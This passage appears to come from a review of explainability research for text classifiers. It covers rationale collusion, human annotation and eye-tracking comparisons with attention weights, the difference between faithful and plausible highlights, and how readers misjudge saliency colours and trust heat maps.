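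The guarantee is only that no unselected word reached the predictor. It doesn't show which of the selected words mattered, how the predictor combined them, or why the selector chose them. The selector reads the entire text, so an unselected word can still affect the label by changing which words the predictor sees.

In the worst case, the selector's choice of text becomes a code for the label. Suppose it learns to pick a comma from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones. The predictor can then label every review correctly from one punctuation mark. The highlight accurately shows the predictor's entire input, but the selector has done the actual classification. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes this collusion, which researchers call degeneration, and cites work arguing that some of the proposed remedies can't guarantee to prevent it. *Boosting Explainability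 through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that degeneration also occurs when selectors and predictors are built from pretrained language models. It also reports outright failures in which the selected words are meaningless.

Training the selector and predictor separately, as FRESH does, prevents them from developing a code together. But the first classifier still learns from the labels, so its scores may favour different words depending on the label it expects, and the second classifier can learn to use that pattern. To check whether an unselected word affected the result, a user has to delete it and rerun both the selector and the predictor.

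## What human judgement of highlighted words establishes

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor reads only the highlighted words, but a person may still find the selection baffling. Researchers have three main ways to study how people judge highlights, whether from these models or from ordinary attention.

| What people do | What researchers measure | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
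| Mark the important words in a text | How well the attention weights match the marks | The highlight falls on words that people count as evidence |
| Judge a finished highlight | Ratings or preferences | People find the highlight convincing |
| Carry out a task with a highlight's help | Accuracy, speed or well-placed trust | The highlight helps with that task |

The physician who assessed CAML's snippets, the students who checked DRUM's rules and the raters of supervised attention all judged finished explanations. People who instead mark words themselves never see a model's highlights, so the highlights can't influence them, and researchers can reuse their marks for any number of models.

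### Marking words in restaurant reviews

Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016) published an early dataset of this kind in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*. They collected annotations from crowd workers who were classifying documents, and used the annotations to evaluate an attention model they had proposed two years earlier.

In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) did the same on a larger scale with Yelp restaurant reviews. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, decided whether a review was positive, negative or neither, and highlighted the words that indicated this.

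These workers earn more if they hurry, so the researchers first looked for signs of random clicking. Workers spent 44 seconds and marked 9 words on 50-word reviews, compared with 70 seconds and 13 words on 100-word reviews, which suggests that they were reading. Eight other participants then tried both marking words as they read and marking them only after reading the whole review and choosing a label. Their preferences were evenly split. Reading first gave slightly higher agreement (73% compared with 69%) and fewer marks that contradicted the chosen label, so the main study used that procedure. Three people annotated each of 5,000 reviews, producing 15,000 sets of marks.

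The annotators marked the words after reaching a verdict, so the marks show how they justified it, which may differ from how they reached it.

The annotators often disagreed. Some marked a few telling words, while others marked whole sentences. One lukewarm review tells readers to "go for it" if they want a quick oriental meal and otherwise to look elsewhere. One annotator called it positive and marked the first phrase, and another called it negative and marked the second.

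Sen and colleagues compared attention weights with the marks using AUC, the chance that a word the annotator marked has a larger weight than one left unmarked, with ties counting as half. Weights unrelated to the marks score 0.5, and a perfect match scores 1. The table covers two recurrent networks with attention, one that reads in both directions and one only from left to right, and a select-then-predict model based on Lei and colleagues' design.

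| Comparison | 50-word reviews | 100-word reviews | 200-word reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Bidirectional network and one annotator | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Bidirectional network and the words all three annotators marked | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Left-to-right network and one annotator | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Select-then-predict model and one annotator | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |

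In short reviews, the bidirectional network's attention weights match one annotator's highlights almost as well as another annotator's highlights do. They match better on the words that all three annotators marked, about five per review. In 200-word reviews, the weights are only slightly better than chance at picking out the words people marked.

The comparison with human agreement puts the annotators at a slight disadvantage. Attention gives each word its own number, but an annotator's marks only divide the words into two groups, which creates many ties. Suppose two people mark 10 and 12 words of a 50-word review and agree on six. Their AUC is about 0.73, and it would probably be higher if they had ranked the words. The select-then-predict model has the same disadvantage, and the researchers also made it select about as few words as people did.

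Accuracy doesn't explain why the bidirectional network's attention looks more human. That network classified 93% of 50-word reviews correctly, and the left-to-right network classified 91%. On 200-word reviews, both classified 88% correctly.

### Word classes and sentiment

Sen and colleagues also compared the kinds of words that people and networks select. In 50-word reviews, adjectives make up 24% of the words that annotators marked and 23% of the bidirectional network's top words. For singular nouns, the figures are 38% and 37%. The two distributions have a correlation of 0.99 across all word classes, which is less impressive given that randomly chosen words reach 0.85.

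The paper reports that both people and the network heavily favour nouns and adjectives, which it puts at 9% and 2% of the whole dataset. However, its percentages for the dataset add up to only about 32%. If we scale them to total 100%, nouns make up about 30% of the text and adjectives about 6%. People and the network then still clearly favour adjectives, but they select nouns only a little more often than expected by chance.

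The last comparison is about sentiment. Using standard lists of positive and negative words, the researchers divided the number of positive words selected by the number of negative words selected for negative reviews, and did the reverse for positive reviews. A low ratio means the selected words fit the review's overall verdict.

| Selected by | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
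| Annotators | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Bidirectional network | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Left-to-right network | 0.06 | 2.28 |
| Select-then-predict model | 0.08 | 0.44 |

In negative reviews, the left-to-right network highlighted more than twice as many positive words as negative ones, yet it classified 91% of the 50-word reviews correctly. Perhaps the hidden state at a positive word also contained information about the complaint before it. Someone who saw only the highlights would think this network was much less accurate than it is.

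Sen and colleagues conclude that attention in bidirectional networks can serve as "human-like explanations for model predictions", though they accept, based on the 2019 experiments, that attention isn't faithful. These positions are compatible if "human-like" describes only which words are highlighted. The results don't show that the network made its prediction the way a person would.

### Eye movements

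Eye-tracking records how long people look at each word without asking them to decide which words matter. Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022) prefer it in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* because, like attention, it gives each word a graded value. They used recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews, and of seven people reading 392 sentences from film reviews and Twitter. They conclude that attention resembles human reading because it favours adjectives, adverbs and sentiment words.

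Looking time is an uncertain measure of importance, though. In their example, "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", readers spent 33% of their time on "mesmerizing", the word that matters most for the sentiment but also the longest. "Achieves" took 23% of the time, "often" and "poetry" 16% each, "film" 7%, and "the" and "a" 2% each, so a longer word never took less time than a shorter one in this sentence.

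Zhao and colleagues also say that the attention mechanism sometimes focuses on the wrong words and that gaze data can correct it. Such corrections may improve a classifier, but they change what the model does. The original weights might have accurately indicated what the uncorrected model relied on.

*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sood, Tannert and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models perform better when they attend to the same words as people. The study tracked the eyes of 23 people who read film plots and answered questions about them. Among recurrent and convolutional networks, greater similarity to human gaze was associated with better performance. XLNet, a transformer, performed best of all, but the study found no such relationship for it. So a developer can't judge a model's accuracy by how closely its attention resembles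 people's.

### Marks on sentence pairs

In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders in Natural Language Inference*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) compared the attention of a recurrent network trained for textual entailment with the human rationales in e-SNLI. They presented the study at a conference in 2021 and posted it online in January 2025. The network's attention often fell on determiners and punctuation, while the annotators had mostly marked nouns, verbs and adjectives.

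They also tried a simple rule that ignores the network's prediction. It leaves out common function words and gives a word a high score if its vector, which represents its meaning, is close to those of the words in the other sentence. This rule matched the human marks better than attention did. Like description matching in the physician's test, it found plausible words without using information about how a model reached its prediction.

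The instructions to annotators also affect which words they mark. In e-SNLI, annotators had to focus on the less obvious words and leave out parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. For the premise "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar" and the hypothesis "Two women are at a bar", this rule excludes most of what makes the hypothesis follow from the premise. A network that relied on the repeated words would score poorly even though it used good evidence.

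### A faithful highlight of a faulty model

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should never use human judgement of an explanation's quality to measure its faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they can't supply a correct explanation to compare it with. They can judge its plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted words seem to support the label.

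Jacovi and Goldberg also object to standards based on the correct answer. An explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a human rationale for "positive" can't show why a model answered "negative".

The problem arises with the classifier trained on reviews by harsh critics who write "film" and generous ones who write "movie". Suppose it relies only on which of those two words appears.

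| Review | Model's label | Word the model relies on | Word a person would mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was dull. | Negative | film | dull |
| The movie was a delight. | Positive | movie | delight |
| The film was a delight. | Negative | film | delight |

A faithful highlight colours "film" or "movie", which the annotators did not mark. Annotators and raters would both prefer an unfaithful highlight that colours "dull" and "delight", the words the annotators did mark. On the first two reviews, that highlight would also persuade a developer that the classifier judges films sensibly.

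The third review reveals a fault whichever word is dark, because the classifier labels it wrongly. But if the test reviews came from the same critics as the training data, few of them would be like this one, and the classifier would seem accurate. The faithful highlight gives the developer a better chance of noticing the fault, because "film" and "movie" would be dark in many reviews.

Real datasets contain such shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that words about animals and the outdoors are unusually common in one class of SNLI's sentence pairs, and that a simple model can predict the label well from the hypothesis alone. They reason that if attention reflects a shortcut like this, the highlight should look implausible to anyone who doesn't know about the bias. So their finding that attention matches human marks poorly is not evidence that the weights are unfaithful.

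The argument against human judgement doesn't apply when a researcher knows part of the right answer. For example, a researcher can plant a spurious word in the training data, confirm that the model depends on it, and then check whether the highlight shows that word. This check relies on an experiment on the model rather than anyone's opinion of the review. Pruthi and colleagues used similar knowledge to show that highlights could hide a model's reliance on pronouns.

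### Whether plausible highlights tend to be faithful

Even if plausibility and faithfulness are different, they might usually occur together. If most models rely mainly on words that people would consider relevant, overlap with human marks would be an easily measured and fairly good sign of faithfulness.

Basu and Chakraborty looked for such a link on e-SNLI. For each sentence pair, they highlighted the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. They then calculated the overlap with the tokens annotators had marked, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. If the highlight has six tokens, the annotators marked four, and two are in both sets, the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. Finally, they correlated this overlap with the highlight's win rate against random words.

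| Model | Attention | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.016 | −0.018 |
| DeepSeek | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Mistral | 0.016 | 0.012 |

Each correlation comes from between 351 and 493 sentence pairs, and none differs significantly from zero. Basu and Chakraborty say they can't rule out a small correlation, because with about 400 pairs they had an 80% chance of detecting one only if it was at least 0.14. The largest correlation, DeepSeek's 0.033, has a rough 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.13. Even at 0.13, overlap would account for less than 2% of the variation in win rates.

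This result may not generalise. It covers three of the seven models in the study and a single dataset, whose annotators had to leave out repeated words. Each win rate comes from only 50 random sets of words, which adds noise that pushes correlations towards zero. GPT-2 is also a poor test case because, in the same paper's comparison of prompts, it labelled only 31 to 34% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, about what guessing among three labels would give. There is therefore little reason to expect its highlights to match human reasons for the correct label.

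The correlation also compares individual highlights from the same model, so it can't show whether a model or method with more plausible highlights on average also has more faithful ones on average. When Zhong and colleagues trained attention on human rationales, plausibility and faithfulness both improved on one of their two datasets. Basu and Chakraborty's result is still a good reason not to use overlap with human marks to decide which of a model's highlights to trust.

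An odd-looking highlight isn't necessarily faithful either. Basu and Chakraborty examined four of the film-review sentences in which Llama 3.1's gradients ranked words such as "a" above the adjectives. These highlights were unfaithful, with a win rate of 0% under both deletion and replacement.

### How readers misread the colours

Readers also have to be able to judge a word's score from its highlight. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how well people do this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words in different shades of red. For each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model.

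The researchers assigned the shades at random because they were studying how people read the colours, not whether the colours were right. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of a word's colour from the effects of its other properties.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so readers do broadly understand the display. But other things also changed the ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, probably because they have a larger coloured area. Beyond that length, the ratings fell again.
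- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour.

The effect of a word's meaning suggests that readers partly rated how important the word would be to them, which is not what they were asked. Their comments support this. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they didn't see why it would matter. A reader might also play down the word "film" because it makes no sense as a reason, even if the highlight correctly shows that the classifier depends on it.

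Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of emotional meaning is less certain, since it was not significant with the real scores and the German study didn't test it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also reports the word-length effect for Wikipedia sentences, using both random and SHAP scores.

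None of these experiments used attention weights, but attention highlights use the same kind of display, so readers probably misread them in similar ways. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length and that adjusting the colours reduced the drift over a session, but neither change makes the underlying scores more faithful.

These distortions also affect studies in which people rate a finished highlight. If one method tends to select long, emotional words and another selects short, neutral ones, raters may think the first method highlighted more important words even when the scores are equal.

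Participants also judged colours relative to one another. One gave the pale word "Best" a rating of 2 because other words in the sentence were darker. This suits attention weights, which are also relative, but it makes the darkest word easy to overrate.

### Performing a task with a highlight

A highlight can help someone perform a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.

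Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly as positive or negative, and its highlights show only punctuation on exactly the 20 it gets wrong. Suppose also that the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions. A reader who accepts every label is right 80 times, while one who reverses the label whenever only punctuation is highlighted is right every time. The heat map works as a confidence score. This example is extreme, but users will benefit a little whenever correct predictions tend to come with more sensible highlights, as Pawar and colleagues hope lawyers will.

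Asking people to predict the model's answer instead of the correct one is a more demanding task. Jacovi and Goldberg mention this method, called forward simulation, as a way to compare an explanation with the model it explains. It would expose the "film" classifier. Readers who had seen "film" highlighted in many negative reviews might predict that the model would call "The film was a delight" negative, while readers who had seen "dull" and "delight" highlighted would predict the opposite. But forward simulation can't prove faithfulness either, because readers of the punctuation heat maps could also learn to predict the model's mistakes.

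Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured trust and reliance, but the title is broader than the experiment. Participants saw photographs of birds rather than text, along with the predictions of VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. The five "attention" explanations were heat maps from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad. None of these shows the attention weights debated in this literature, and Bastings and Filippova recommend methods of this general kind as alternatives to attention.

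The researchers assigned 180 people with no background in machine learning to nine groups of about 20. Five groups each saw one type of heat map. Three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how much a concept like stripes mattered, or what change to the image would have produced a different answer. The last group saw only the predictions. After a familiarisation period, participants judged whether the model would classify images correctly.

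Akula and Zhu define justified positive trust as the percentage of correctly classified images that a participant expected the model to get right. Justified negative trust is the percentage of misclassified images that the participant expected the model to get wrong. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. These measures are better than asking people whether they trust a model, because someone who trusts every prediction scores 100% on justified positive trust but 0% on justified negative trust.

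On all three measures, the heat-map groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. The groups shown concepts or changed images did significantly better than the heat-map groups. Participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. The heat maps also didn't help people tell a more reliable network from a less reliable one.

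With about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that heat maps have no effect. A follow-up study of changes over several sessions had only eight participants, too few to compare so many explanations. The results suggest that people without training get little from heat maps of images, even those produced by methods designed to measure importance. They don't show whether coloured words help someone reading a discharge summary.

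There is little recent evidence on that question apart from the doubts of the medical experts in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from July 2026, treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. It includes a user study in which people check a model's verdicts on factual claims, but the study is about evidence and explanations written as sentences, not highlighted words.

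### Highlights as a reading aid

A plausible highlight can be useful even if the model didn't rely on the highlighted words. If it leads someone checking a diagnosis code to the right passage of a discharge summary, they can judge from the passage itself whether the code is right. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is important to measure for some purposes, and object only when researchers treat it as evidence of faithfulness.

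Human marks are an appropriate standard for highlights used as a reading aid. The words that all of Sen and colleagues' annotators marked are presumably the ones a hurried reader would most want to see. The bidirectional network found these words fairly well in 50-word reviews but did much worse in 200-word reviews, where a reading aid would save more time.

Attention should also be compared with other ways of finding evidence. Description matching did about as well as attention on diagnosis codes, a large language model came closer than attention to the professionals' marks, and the word-similarity rule did better on sentence pairs. Attention weights are easy to obtain, but this is a small advantage if another tool finds better passages.

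A reading aid can do harm if people read only the highlighted parts. A highlight for pneumonia might colour "cough and fever" but not a later sentence, "no sign of pneumonia". The user would then approve a wrong code faster than without the highlight. A fair trial would include wrong predictions and measure how many of them users catch, as well as how much time the highlights save. It would compare highlighted text with plain text and a simple search tool.

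The wording of the display matters too. A user can check "Possible evidence for this code" by reading the summary, but not "Why the model chose this code", which is a claim about the model.
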